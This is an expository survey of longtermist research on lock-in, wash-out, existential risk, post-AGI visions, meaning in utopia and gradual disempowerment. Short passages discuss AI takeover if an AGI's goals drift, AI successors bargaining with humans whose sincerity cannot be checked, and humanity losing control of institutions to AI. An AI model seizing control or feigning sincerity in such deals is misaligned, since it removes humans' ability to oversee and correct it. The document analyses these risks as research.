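These arguments matter when choosing what to work on only if effort can change the result. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), by Moorhouse and Carlo Leonardo Attubato, illustrates this with a city council vote. A campaigner might think a bill has an even chance of passing because the members are undecided. Or the campaigner might know that the members will follow the mayor, but not which side the mayor is on. The odds are even in both cases, but lobbying the members is more worthwhile in the first.

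A 10% chance of flourishing might mean that the outcome could still go either way. It might also mean that humanity is almost certain to fall short or almost certain to succeed, and nobody knows which. Success could be close to certain if, for example, good institutions and good habits of reasoning kept improving each other once they passed some threshold.

In Moorhouse and Attubato's model, a unit of effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor whatever the true probability is. An effort that multiplies the odds by 1.1 raises a 50% chance to about 52.4%, but a 1% chance only to about 1.1%. For small efforts, the gain is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the true probability. When p is uncertain, the expected gain is proportional to m(1 − m) minus the variance of p, where m is the mean of p.

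If the true chance of flourishing is known to be 10%, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. If instead there is a 90% probability that the true chance is 1% and a 10% probability that it is 91%, the average is still 10%, but the expected figure falls to about 0.017, so the same effort achieves less than a fifth as much.

Moorhouse's estimate is less extreme. He thinks the true chance is most likely close to zero, with about a 10% probability that it is between 10% and 95% and a small probability that it is close to 100%. In his view, the present world leaves the question more open than it might have been, because humanity is not obviously heading for a rigid global government but is not notably wise or cooperative either. By his numbers, uncertainty about the true chance reduces the expected effect of work on flourishing by about 60%.

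The same reasoning applies to survival, but he expects a smaller reduction because people know more about survival. Nuclear near misses suggest that survival isn't guaranteed, while humanity's record so far shows that it can survive with current technology. After both adjustments, work on survival looks about twice as promising relative to work on flourishing as it did before.

The model is limited by its assumption that the same effort changes the odds of flourishing by the same factor whether flourishing is nearly impossible or nearly certain. The comparison with survival also assumes that effort influences the odds of both equally. Moorhouse is cautious about drawing large conclusions and calls even a twofold change small, given how uncertain everything else is. A twofold change is small compared with the 36-fold advantage in scale that flourishing has in MacAskill's example, where S is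 80% and F is 10%, but it could change the decision of someone who thought the two problems were about equally promising.

He recommends focusing mostly on how promising particular projects are. He also suggests that people working on survival favour projects that would help most in worlds where the survivors are likely to flourish, because survival is worth more in those worlds.

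## Historical evidence on whether choices made now can last

Work on flourishing improves the long-run future only if its effects last. Extinction looks like the clearest example of a lasting effect, because an extinct species doesn't come back. But later generations can repeal a fair constitution or abandon a humane moral code. Over millions of years, almost anything people achieve now might be reversed, or might have happened without them. Critics say such effects "wash out". If everything except extinction washes out, people who care about the long run should concentrate on keeping humanity alive, even if the resulting future is mediocre.

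The main reply is MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), part of Forethought's "Better Futures" series. He argues that events within the lifetimes of people alive today could settle much of the future's course. He expects the variance in the future's value (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or AI takeover. That estimate is a personal judgement, and the case for it relies more on technology that doesn't exist yet than on history.

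### What it takes for a change to last

MacAskill looks for what he calls persistent path-dependence, meaning effects that could easily not have happened, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's existence, and predictably change the expected value of the future. He finds "lock-in" an awkward term because it suggests a state nobody can leave, even though a dictator might be free to change his mind at any time for a million years and never do so.

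He prefers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which says a feature of society becomes locked in when notable uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run gives way to a much smaller set of realistic possibilities. The feature can still keep changing. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after building superintelligence, its system of government might change many times, but which country won could still affect the future. Uncertainty falls by degrees, so there is no sharp line between lock-in and weaker kinds of influence.

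Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* adds the condition that the better state has to last, and the worse state would also have lasted without the change. Suppose campaigners win legal rights for digital minds in 2040, and the rights survive for a million years. If governments would have granted the same rights in 2090 anyway, the campaign improved only fifty of those years.

### More control over the future

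Rulers have always died, and none have been able to choose exactly what their successors would value or build institutions that reliably pursued their goals after their deaths. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove all these limits.

A single country or alliance that dominated the world and wanted its constitution to last indefinitely could train an AGI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal. It could then build military and police robots that obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in disputes. Storing copies of the AGI in many places would protect it from destruction. The AI systems handling daily enforcement might drift as they learned, so the government could reload the original AGI to check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. No human official or soldier would have to cooperate.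 Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify the goals of the other's AI systems.

This plan works only if its designers can give an AGI exactly the goal they intend and keep that goal from changing. If they can't, the constitution is no safer than it would be with human judges, and the AGI might take over.

Longer lives would have a similar effect. Digital minds don't age, and AI-driven medical research might stop humans from ageing too. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, and without outside interference the regime might never have ended.

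People could also pass on their values by designing their successors. Most future minds will probably be AI systems, whose preferences their makers can choose, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator whose subjects were all designed to approve of him would not need surveillance. A free society could also stop moral change by designing its successors to share its morals. If moral progress depends partly on new generations who see things differently, that society could lose this source of progress.

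People may also become able to redesign themselves. A religious zealot could make their faith immune to any future evidence, and social pressure might lead ordinary people to lock in their attitudes in the same way. Some changes would leave people little reason to reverse them later, as when someone chooses to want to obey a particular teacher and to want to keep that desire.

### Fewer disruptions

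A ruler with all these tools could still lose power because of a new invention, a natural disaster, a mistake or a foreign rival. MacAskill expects AI to make such disruptions rarer. Better forecasting would help leaders avoid mistakes and prepare for disasters. If AI sped up research until society had discovered nearly everything it could, few inventions would remain to upset the existing order.

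Rivals might also disappear, because capabilities could grow so fast during an intelligence explosion that a small lead soon becomes decisive. Forethought adds that a country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by claiming unowned resources in the solar system, which might give it a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. It could then outgrow other countries without fighting them.

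Several powers might also survive in a permanent balance if territory became much easier to defend than to conquer. Castles and trenches once favoured defenders, but attackers eventually found ways around them. MacAskill thinks that defenders of star systems will, more likely than not, have a permanent advantage. An attacker would have to move resources across many light years and would probably be seen doing so, and dust around the system could make fast travel too dangerous. The original division of space might then last indefinitely. That division could happen early, because launching small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to every other galaxy within reach, would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. But MacAskill doesn't think fixed borders alone would amount to lock-in, since ideas could still spread across them.

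Leaders don't need all of this technology at the start. A world government that could keep power for 10 years might use that time to find a way to keep it for another 20, and then another 40. After ten such stages, it would have ruled for more than 10,000 years. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He thinks it may already be possible, since AGI could arrive within years or decades.

The idea makes permanent rule look less far-fetched, but every stage has to succeed. If each stage has a 90% chance of success, the chance of getting through ten is about 35%. If each has a 99% chance, it is about 90%. For the process to continue indefinitely, the risk of failure has to shrink quickly from one stage to the next. MacAskill's mechanisms are reasons to think the risk might shrink that quickly.

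### What history shows

People with power have often tried to make their beliefs permanent, and some have made them last a long time. In 1209, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. According to MacAskill, the crusade had killed about 200,000 of them by 1229, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

After Mary I of England became queen in 1553, she tried to restore Catholicism by having Protestants burned at the stake and ordering everyone to attend Mass. She died childless in 1558, and her Protestant half-sister, Elizabeth I, succeeded her. Within a year, Elizabeth's Act of Uniformity had outlawed the Catholic Mass and penalised people for missing Anglican services. Mary's policy collapsed because she died and couldn't choose her successor's beliefs, two of the limits that MacAskill thinks AI could remove.

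The US Constitution is an example of a contingent choice that lasted. Delegates drafted it in 1787, and it might easily have failed, since Virginia ratified it by only 89 votes to 79 and New York by 30 to 27. It is still in force almost 240 years later, in a country that has become far more powerful. MacAskill suggests that its drafters may turn out to have shaped the very long-run future, if the United States builds superintelligence first and AGI-enforced institutions then preserve liberal ideas.

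How much of the founders' work lasted depends on how one describes it. Their liberal principles survived in a modified form, but the Constitution they wrote in 1787 also protected slavery. That protection was one of the most important parts of the settlement, and it lasted only until the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, after a civil war.

MacAskill uses religious and political purges mainly to show that people in power often try to entrench themselves, and would probably try again with better tools. The cases support that claim well, but they don't show how often such attempts succeed, because he picked them as examples of people trying. They also mix different tasks, since wiping out a small sect is probably easier than keeping a doctrine unchanged for centuries. None of the cases covers even a thousand years, while the argument is about millions of years.

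He argues that the long record of change may not continue, just as a ball on a roulette wheel moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot. This is a fair reply to the view that the past rules out lock-in, but the comparison can't show that history will settle too.

MacAskill also thinks some past actions have had lasting effects of predictable value. For example, early inventions made later technology arrive sooner, so each later generation was richer than it would have been. But he judges these effects with knowledge the inventors didn't have. Tarsney finds it hard to name anyone who correctly predicted the effects of their actions even centuries ahead, though founders of dynasties and family fortunes may be exceptions.

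### Whether extinction and AI takeover are lasting losses

Extinction also differs less from other outcomes than it seems to, because another species from Earth, or aliens, might take humanity's place. MacAskill and Trammell suggest roughly even odds for each kind of replacement. On those odds, there is only about a one-in-four chance that this part of the cosmos would stay empty. If replacements would be as good as humanity on average, preventing extinction would be worth about 75% less than if nothing could replace us.

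Someone who works to prevent extinction therefore mostly affects who occupies this part of the universe, and has to believe that whoever replaced humans wouldn't be much better. That belief is a judgement about the quality of civilisations millions of years from now, which sceptics about flourishing say nobody can make.

Likewise, AI takeover is a long-term loss only if the AI systems would build a worse civilisation than humans would. MacAskill sees no strong reason why people should be entitled to a view on this but not on whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future.

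A sceptic could answer that some comparisons are easier than others. Americans and Chinese people have much in common, while a misaligned AI might want something no human would choose. MacAskill replies that futures run by humans could still differ enormously in value, as he and Moorhouse argue elsewhere in the series. Even if he is right, such differences can be hard to predict.

### How quickly effects wash out

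Tarsney tries to measure how much washing out matters by comparing two ways of spending $1 million. One funds a public health programme that yields 10,000 years of healthy life. The other funds research that raises the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years. To make the research look weak, he assumes it raises this chance by only one in 50 trillion.

After those thousand years, "nullifying events" can cancel the benefit. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the research saved, or a new civilisation might have arisen to replace it if the research had not been done. If such events happen at an average rate *r* per year, the chance that the benefit still exists after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). The research beats the health programme only if these events are rare enough.

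| Assumptions | How rare nullifying events must be |
|---|---|
| Humanity settles space at a tenth of the speed of light | Less than one every 7,400 years |
| Humanity never leaves the solar system | Less than one every 83 million years |
| Humanity never leaves, but the solar system supports 100 times as much value and the research raises the chance of survival by one in 10 billion | Less than one every 170 years |

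History provides little evidence about rates like these. A constitution would have about a 79% chance of lasting 240 years if constitutions fell once every 1,000 years on average, and about a 97% chance if they fell once every 7,400 years. The survival of the US Constitution so far therefore only slightly favors the lower rate.

Uncertainty raises the expected value of the long-term option. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that humanity settles space and, if it does, one chance in a thousand that nullifying events happen no more than once every million years. The research then has about 47 times the expected value of the health programme. But nearly all of that value comes from a one-in-a-million scenario, and even then the research has only a tiny chance of making any difference. Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the far future holds for people who maximise expected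 value, but may depend on an extreme willingness to bet on tiny probabilities.

He also suspects that the effects of changing values and institutions fade faster than those of reducing existential risk, because later people can more easily undo such changes, or make them if the first attempt fails. A reform with a 0.2% chance of reversal each year would last 500 years on average. Tarsney thinks a replacement for an extinct humanity would arise at most once every million years, so the effect of preventing extinction could last thousands of times longer.

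MacAskill's mechanisms are reasons to expect the rate of reversal to fall after AGI. If an AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, the 0.2% figure would be a poor guide to how long that constitution would last. Tarsney's model can allow for this, since a reform can have its own rate of reversal. He also accepts that some features of society might be prone to lock-in, but worries that people don't understand societies well enough to know which ones.

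### Whether anyone can tell good effects from bad

Philosophers use "cluelessness" to mean that people may have no idea whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad overall. This differs from washing out, where effects fade over time, because an effect could last forever and still be a disaster. For example, a treaty that permanently divided up space might prevent a terrible war, or it might give most of the universe to people who use it badly.

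The evidence on forecasting is discouraging. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political predictions fell towards chance about five years ahead, although Tarsney points out that it remained significantly better than chance. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. Small differences in present conditions may also have very large effects later, as they do in the weather.

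Tarsney thinks the obstacle is a lack of knowledge more than a lack of power. He imagines an ordinary person who knows the true probability of every consequence of every action. That person could write a book of instructions for world leaders and include enough new theorems and accurate predictions to convince them to follow it. If he is right, learning more about which changes last and which are good could be valuable even before anyone knows what to do.

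MacAskill's best example of an effect that is predictably good or bad is global dictatorship. People who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. A dictator never has to hear opposing arguments, and people with different moral views lose the chance to trade with each other. We don't need to know what the best future looks like to see that such a ruler is unlikely to produce it, so the argument is fairly convincing. It supports preventing concentrations of power more than it supports making any particular set of values permanent.

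In other areas, it is less clear whether an intervention would do good or harm. MacAskill notes that many people who work on s-risks have concluded that they have no idea how to reduce them. Work on survival has the same problem, since it is just as hard to know whether humanity's replacements would be better or worse.

### Continuing risk

A lasting improvement is worth little if civilisation doesn't last. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a simple model in which every century has the same value *v* and the same extinction risk *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Removing all of this century's risk, but none of the risk in later centuries, adds exactly *v*, however high *r* is.

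Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but he also expects high risk to lower the value of other long-run improvements. The table's last column applies his formula to a reform that makes every future century 10% better. All values are in units of *v*.

| Risk per century | Expected value of the future | Gain from removing this century's risk | Gain from a permanent 10% improvement |
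|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2% | 49 | 1 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1 | 99.9 |

Raising the risk from 0.1% to 20% per century makes the reform about 250 times less valuable. This seriously weakens the claim that work on flourishing does vastly more good than helping people alive today. It matters less to the choice between flourishing and survival, because if only the risks after this century rise, both gains shrink by the same proportion. MacAskill and Trammell could therefore leave later risks out of their comparison.

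Many people who think existential risk is currently high expect it to fall soon, a view known as the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% after that. Thorstad calculates that cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth 16*v*. If the dangerous period lasted fifty centuries, the same cut would be worth only about 0.1*v*. He doubts that growing wisdom, greater wealth or space settlement will bring the risk down fast enough. He leaves open whether AI could, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that manages the dangers. MacAskill thinks such control is also one way values could become permanent, so a lasting improvement may be most likely in a world where power is dangerously concentrated.

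*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum critique of Thorstad's argument, objects to treating extinction risk as known. The post quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to be nearly sure that humanity will, or won't, survive for a billion years. It also cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks a common estimate of the risk, 0.1% per year, is at least ten times too high.

Thorstad's formula values the future at 4*v* if the risk is 20% per century and at 999*v* if it is 0.1%. Someone who thinks these two risks are equally likely should average the two values, which gives about 500*v*. Putting the average risk, about 10%, into the formula instead gives only about 9*v*. Even a 1% credence in the lower risk raises the expected value from 4*v* to about 14*v*. Most of that value comes from the less likely possibility, which is a mild version of the reliance on small probabilities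 that worries Tarsney.

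## Scenario work on what a good post-AGI society would be

No past society had AI that could do almost all of its work, so some researchers study post-AGI societies by imagining them in advance. They describe how a possible society would function, ask what would keep it stable, and list what would have to be true for people to reach it. Then they look for missing steps and contradictions.

Scenario work can show that a vision is incoherent, for example because it needs an institution that its own principles rule out. It can also show which problems still need solving, but not how likely the vision is. A detailed description tends to be more convincing than a vague one, even though each added detail is one more thing that could be false. If a vision needs five independent assumptions and each has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only about 33%, and researchers rarely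 have any basis for the 80% figure.

### Viatopia

MacAskill thinks that almost nobody has described what should come after superintelligence, and that society will otherwise get whatever markets and geopolitics happen to produce. In *Viatopia*, a January 2026 Forethought essay, he proposes aiming for an intermediate state on track for a near-best future. He compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should go but can tell that higher ground would give them a better view.

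MacAskill contrasts this with two older approaches. Utopians decide what the ideal society is and aim straight for it. He objects that every generation has felt confident about its ideal, and that later generations have found the mistakes obvious. The opposite approach is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, without any picture of where society should be going. Karl Popper called this piecemeal engineering, and the futurist Kevin Kelly called it protopianism. MacAskill has more sympathy for it, but he thinks it fails when many huge problems arrive together. For example, it gives no way to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain time for better security and coordination.

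The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that there are also societal primary goods, which would benefit a society whatever future its members were aiming for. His provisional list is:

- plenty of material goods
- advanced science and technology
- enough coordination to prevent wars and other contests that leave everyone worse off
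- the means to benefit from trade
- a very small risk of catastrophe

A society could have all of these and still use them badly, so MacAskill also lists conditions that would help it choose a good direction. It should keep a wide variety of futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and organise public deliberation so that better arguments win over time. It should make decisions in ways that help people get as much as possible of what they value. It should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

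In a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, MacAskill discussed hard choices that remain open, including how widely to distribute power, whether AI systems and future generations should have any, and when and how to make the major decisions. He strongly favours spreading power widely. Some people who worry about existential risk would rather have one powerful actor guide humanity through the dangerous period, since many separate actors might each be able to cause a catastrophe. MacAskill replies that any single actor probably has the wrong moral views and, like a dictator, would be poorly placed to correct them.

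MacAskill therefore thinks a coalition of democracies would be safer than one country building superintelligence alone. If each of five democracies had an independent 30% chance of turning authoritarian, the chance that all five would do so is about 0.2%. The real figure would be higher if a common cause affected them all, such as AI that made coups easier everywhere. He admits that such a coalition would itself concentrate power.

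One reader of Forethought's newsletter thought it was utopian to expect humanity to reach a useful consensus, since people have failed to agree on much easier things. Another worried that AI companies and the public would not agree to slow down before irreversible changes began.

### The long reflection and its institutions

The long reflection, the period of safety and debate that Ord and MacAskill have promoted, is one form viatopia could take. People would first make catastrophe very unlikely, then work out their values, and only then make choices they couldn't reverse. Other versions needn't have a separate period of debate. For example, a society might let communities try different ways of living and learn from the results.

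On a longtermist view, waiting loses little. If civilisation could last a billion years, 10,000 years of reflection would take up one part in 100,000 of that time, so the delay would be worthwhile if it raised the expected value of the future by more than that fraction. But this assumes that the people reflecting stay in control. If humans are about to lose their influence to AI systems, or one country is about to dominate the rest, waiting could leave the decisions to them.

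It may also be impossible to postpone the biggest decisions until humanity is safe. Reducing existential risk to a negligible level would probably require irreversible choices about global government, space settlement, changes to human minds and the use of AI, which are exactly the choices people were supposed to think about during the long reflection. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the EA Forum, calls this the central paradox of the long reflection. It is also unclear who would decide that the reflection was over, since nobody has explained this.

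The survey raises a related objection to any plan for keeping options open. Such a plan needs institutions that stop people from closing off options, and those institutions might become permanent. A rule that forbids permanent rules has to be permanent itself, because otherwise someone could repeal it and then lock in whatever they like.

One answer is to make the institutions hard to change but not impossible, like a constitution that people can amend only with broad agreement. This avoids the contradiction, but the threshold for change is difficult to set. If a small majority can abolish an institution, the institution won't protect anyone from that majority, but if almost everyone has to agree, a few people who benefit from the institution can keep it forever. The original choice of threshold would matter even more if an AGI enforced the rules exactly as written.

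MacAskill's analogy is the US Constitutional Convention, which he describes as locking in a process that allowed experiments instead of locking in an outcome. But a process also determines who takes part, and enslaved people had no say in the American one. A process for deciding humanity's future would have to decide early whether digital minds could vote, for example, and those left out might have no way to join later.

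One newsletter reader suggested that a viatopia should never end. People would treat every answer about how to live as provisional, however sure they became. That would guard against mistakes that seemed wise at the time, but the institutions that keep options open would have to last indefinitely.

### Five kinds of positive vision

The EA Forum survey sorts positive visions into five overlapping clusters and presents them as visions that people can combine. For instance, abundance might make a liberal society easier to maintain, and people might live in that society while they reflect on what to do next.

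In the first cluster, cooperation through abundance, people become so rich that fighting over resources is a bad gamble. AI agents make it easy to find partners, negotiate and enforce agreements, and defence takes fewer resources than attack. To see why wealth might help, suppose two countries each have one unit of resources and value *x* units at *x* / (1 + *x*). Even if fighting used up no resources, a country would risk its unit to win both only if its chance of victory was above 75%. If each country had 1,000 units, it would need a chance above 99.95%.

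This argument depends on diminishing returns. A country that valued every unit of wealth equally would fight whenever its chance of winning was above 50%, however rich it was. Abundance also does not settle contests for status, because only one party can be first. The main gap is the period before abundance arrives, when countries or companies that expect enormous wealth might scramble to secure the best position, and those that get ahead might write the rules in their own favour.

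Liberal pluralists want different groups to pursue their own ideas of a good life, with nobody able to impose theirs on others. People enforce this through their right to leave, which makes it hard for a community to trap them. The main assumption is that this right would still protect people when some actors are vastly more capable than others. Somebody has to stop a superintelligent AI, or the people who control it, from preventing people from leaving.

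The survey finds no convincing account of who would protect exit rights. The protector would need power over every community, and nobody could leave its reach. States already play this role in liberal societies, but the gap in power could be far larger after AGI. Digital minds pose a further problem, because their makers could design them never to want to leave, however badly their lives were going. Preventing that would mean controlling which minds people may create.

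Viatopia and the long reflection are both classed as waypoint futures. Their supporters want to keep options open because people don't yet know enough to commit, and they mainly assume that learning more is worth the delay. A liberal pluralist might protect the right to leave a community permanently because domination is wrong, whereas someone who valued that right only as part of a waypoint could drop it once people knew what was best. The main unsolved problem is how to keep a waypoint from gradually becoming permanent.

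In a more pessimistic group of scenarios, humanity bargains with its AI successors. Humans accept a limited part of the universe, and the AI systems leave them alone there. The AI systems would need a reason to keep the bargain. For example, they might want other powerful agents to trust them to honour deals. But people would need to know that the AI was sincere. If they could read its mind well enough to check, they could probably have built an AI that shared their values and wouldn't need the bargain.

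Deals made before an AI was almost certain to win might be more realistic, because humans would still have some leverage. After that, they would have little to bargain with and would have to take what the AI offered. MacAskill gives the example of an AI with a 50% chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars. If the AI valued every dollar equally, buying it off would take at least $500 trillion. An AI with a strong preference for certainty might accept far less. Even then, it couldn't sue a company that broke its promise, and it might suspect that the offer was a test.

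In the last cluster, AI systems work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. In Yudkowsky's version, coherent extrapolated volition, the system would act only on wishes that humanity would strongly share under those conditions, and would stop if it found none. A decentralised version would give each person an AI that represented their improved preferences and bargained with other people's AIs.

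Both versions assume that an AI can extrapolate preferences without distorting them. The main problem is that people couldn't check the result, because they would have to compare it with opinions they don't yet hold. Somebody would also have to decide in advance whether to include animals and digital minds. The decentralised version has the further weakness that if everyone shares a serious moral error, each person's AI may just help them act on it more effectively.

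### The missing transition

The survey's main finding is that most of these visions describe a destination or a stable way of living but not how to get there. The dangerous period would come when AI systems were very capable but institutions for cooperation were still incomplete and nobody knew who would hold power. A supporter of exit rights, for example, would have to explain who could set up effective courts before any company or state became powerful enough to ignore them.

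This is one author's judgement, and the author acknowledges that the visions come almost entirely from people in AI safety, effective altruism, the related rationalist community and analytic philosophy. Still, readers can easily check the finding against the five clusters, each of which has this gap. The gap matters for the case for working on flourishing because people can act only on the steps between now and the good future.

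Company leaders often describe a simpler future in which AI cures diseases and provides cheap energy. The survey describes those things as well worth having but expresses doubt that society would stop there. People would still compete for status and have to decide who governs.

The survey also argues that people often disagree about visions because they disagree about facts. Someone who mainly fears that terrorists will misuse AI may accept more concentrated power, while someone who mainly fears lock-in will want it spread out. If attack is much easier than defence, a world with many independent powers looks unstable. People who expect a sufficiently capable mind to discover moral truth have more reason to trust a single process of reflection. These disputes are about facts, so describing the visions in more detail won't resolve them.

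One proposal is to develop tools that help people reason, forecast, negotiate and coordinate before AI becomes too powerful. This is useful in nearly every vision, which makes it a sensible default for someone who doesn't know which one to favour. But the same tools might help a small group plan how to seize power, so it matters who gets them first.

### Purpose when machines do everything better

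Most visions are also vague about what humans would do. Humans might keep making the important decisions, live comfortably in a world that AI systems run, or give way to other kinds of minds. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers a future in which people develop superintelligence safely, use it well, and can redesign human nature itself. He asks what the point of human life would be in this "post-instrumental" condition, where human effort is no longer needed for any practical purpose.

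In a review of *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. Under shallow redundancy, machines do people's jobs. Bostrom's answer is a leisure culture that teaches people to live well through hobbies, art, sport, nature and conversation. He supports this with historical examples, and researchers can partly test it by studying people who live without work. Under deep redundancy, even the effort behind leisure becomes unnecessary. Tiny robots could keep people fit while they slept, and brain editing could give them new skills without study.

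Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* arranges Bostrom's answers by how much a person demands of a worthwhile life:

- Someone who only wants to feel good could have safe, endlessly varied bliss, including the feeling that life is deeply meaningful.
- Someone who thinks that is cheating could appreciate art and scientific truths with an enhanced mind, or enjoy modest pleasures that don't run out, such as a cup of tea.
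- Someone who needs effort and possible failure could play games or climb mountains, since using a machine to reach the top wouldn't count.
- Someone who needs to help others could rely on artificial purpose. One person might arrange to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, which gives the friend a reason to climb.
- Someone who rejects that arrangement as a gimmick could take part in religious rituals or honour an ancestor's wish to be remembered, which a machine can't do on their behalf.

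The Everest arrangement does seem contrived, because the climber only prevents a harm that the other person created for the purpose. The last answer is more convincing to people who already have such commitments, but it gives other people no reason to adopt them.

Bostrom also discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. Human lives would not meet this requirement if AI did everything better. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough, and develops his own theory in which meaning doesn't require producing anything. He adds that extraordinary beauty and pleasure might make up for any lost meaning.

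Hammerton finds Bostrom's discussion valuable but incomplete. Bostrom doesn't defend a way of weighing pleasure against meaning, which he would need in order to show that pleasure makes up for lost meaning. He also shows that one plausible theory allows meaningful lives in utopia, but not that this theory is better than its rivals. Hammerton thinks many readers will wonder why such a distant problem deserves so much attention now. Bostrom answers that civilisation may soon have to choose what kind of future it wants, but Hammerton complains that Bostrom never connects the book's details to that choice.

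The Astral Codex Ten reviewer has a different worry, that Bostrom hasn't taken his own assumptions far enough. Weightlifting might lose its excitement if a computer could predict from a person's genes and training exactly how much they would lift. Religion might become a chore like filing taxes if superintelligence proved which faith was true. The reviewer wanted stories about daily life in Bostrom's utopia, partly because he wasn't sure he could write a convincing one. The sports objection seems weaker for people who compete mainly with themselves, since a runner can enjoy a personal best even if a computer predicted it.

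The reviewer preferred Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones where utopian technology doesn't work, so that a climber who falls can die. Such zones would restore stakes, but society would have to decide whether to rescue a dying climber who had promised to refuse help and then begged for it.

If a meaningful life requires making a real difference, every future in which machines do everything better lacks something important, unless people deliberately keep some tasks for themselves. The EA Forum survey describes a similar vision, in which people build tools that strengthen human thinking but avoid building autonomous agents. If appreciating the good is enough for a meaningful life, people don't need to reserve any tasks for themselves.

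### Institutions that no longer need people

Bostrom assumes a society that keeps providing for people who contribute nothing. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why a society would do that. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system rebelled, because companies, governments and individuals would keep replacing people with cheaper and better machines.

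They argue that institutions currently serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and institutions can't function without human work and thought. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending and workers receive about 60% of income. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator depends on police officers who might refuse an order. Harmful ideologies also tend to disappear if they destroy the communities that believe in them.

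AI could weaken all of these ties. A company that insisted on having humans make its decisions would lose business to faster rivals, and a country that did so might fall behind militarily. People might get no warning from their wages, because in one economic model wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can do harm, even though healthy institutions might be expected to correct failing ones. Tobacco companies, for example, used their wealth to shape laws and public attitudes. Attempts to help can also create new weaknesses. If a government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, it solves the immediate problem of poverty, but it then no longer needs citizens' taxes, while citizens depend on it for everything.

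Their best evidence for this last step comes from rentier states, whose governments live mainly on income from oil or similar sources. These governments can pay off powerful groups and tend to be less responsive to ordinary citizens. The comparison is useful but limited, because rentier states still need human soldiers and officials and so can't show what happens when a state needs hardly anyone. A country with strong democratic institutions before AGI might also behave better than many oil states have.

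In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable but lose influence. If the economy grew a thousandfold and the human share fell from 100% to 1%, people would be ten times richer but have almost no say in how the economy was run. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials, and people can no longer afford necessities.

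*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that technological progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose power. Mass unemployment might instead cause a political backlash that stops this process while voters still have power. Kulveit and colleagues think restraint would be hard to maintain, because a country that gave up the economic benefits of AI could fall behind those that didn't. The strength of this competitive pressure is uncertain, so their argument establishes a plausible danger more than a likely outcome.

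"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes measuring how much influence people are losing, limiting AI systems' power to own assets or make critical decisions, and giving people AI delegates that argue for their interests. It presents limits on AI mainly as a way to gain time. It also says that nobody has a compelling positive vision of how very capable AI could become part of society while people keep meaningful influence.

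The problem belongs to both agendas. Kulveit and colleagues call permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe in the broad sense. In MacAskill's scheme, it would be a failure to Survive only if it left a future of almost no value. If people lived comfortably but without influence, the loss would probably fall under Flourishing. Measures that keep institutions responsive might prevent either outcome.

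### The post-AGI workshops

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, helped convene a workshop on these questions in July 2025. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* lists talks on economics, law, culture and game theory. In one, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether goodness can compete with "locusts", agents that use every available resource to copy themselves as fast as possible.

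A simple calculation illustrates his worry. Suppose two states would each grow by 20% a year if they reinvested everything they could. One spends a tenth of that money on its citizens' welfare instead, which cuts its growth to 18%. After 100 years, the other state's economy is more than five times as large. But if welfare takes only a thousandth of the money, the gap after a century is less than 2%. Great wealth could therefore make it cheap to look after people, unless AI systems drive up the price of the land and energy that people need.

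Two other speakers disagreed about how competition between states affects citizens. Morgan MacInnes, presenting work with Allan Dafoe, argued that it sometimes forces governments to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell used evolutionary game theory to argue that citizens' welfare can survive in a stable balance if only two states compete. His result may not apply to a world with many competing states or companies.

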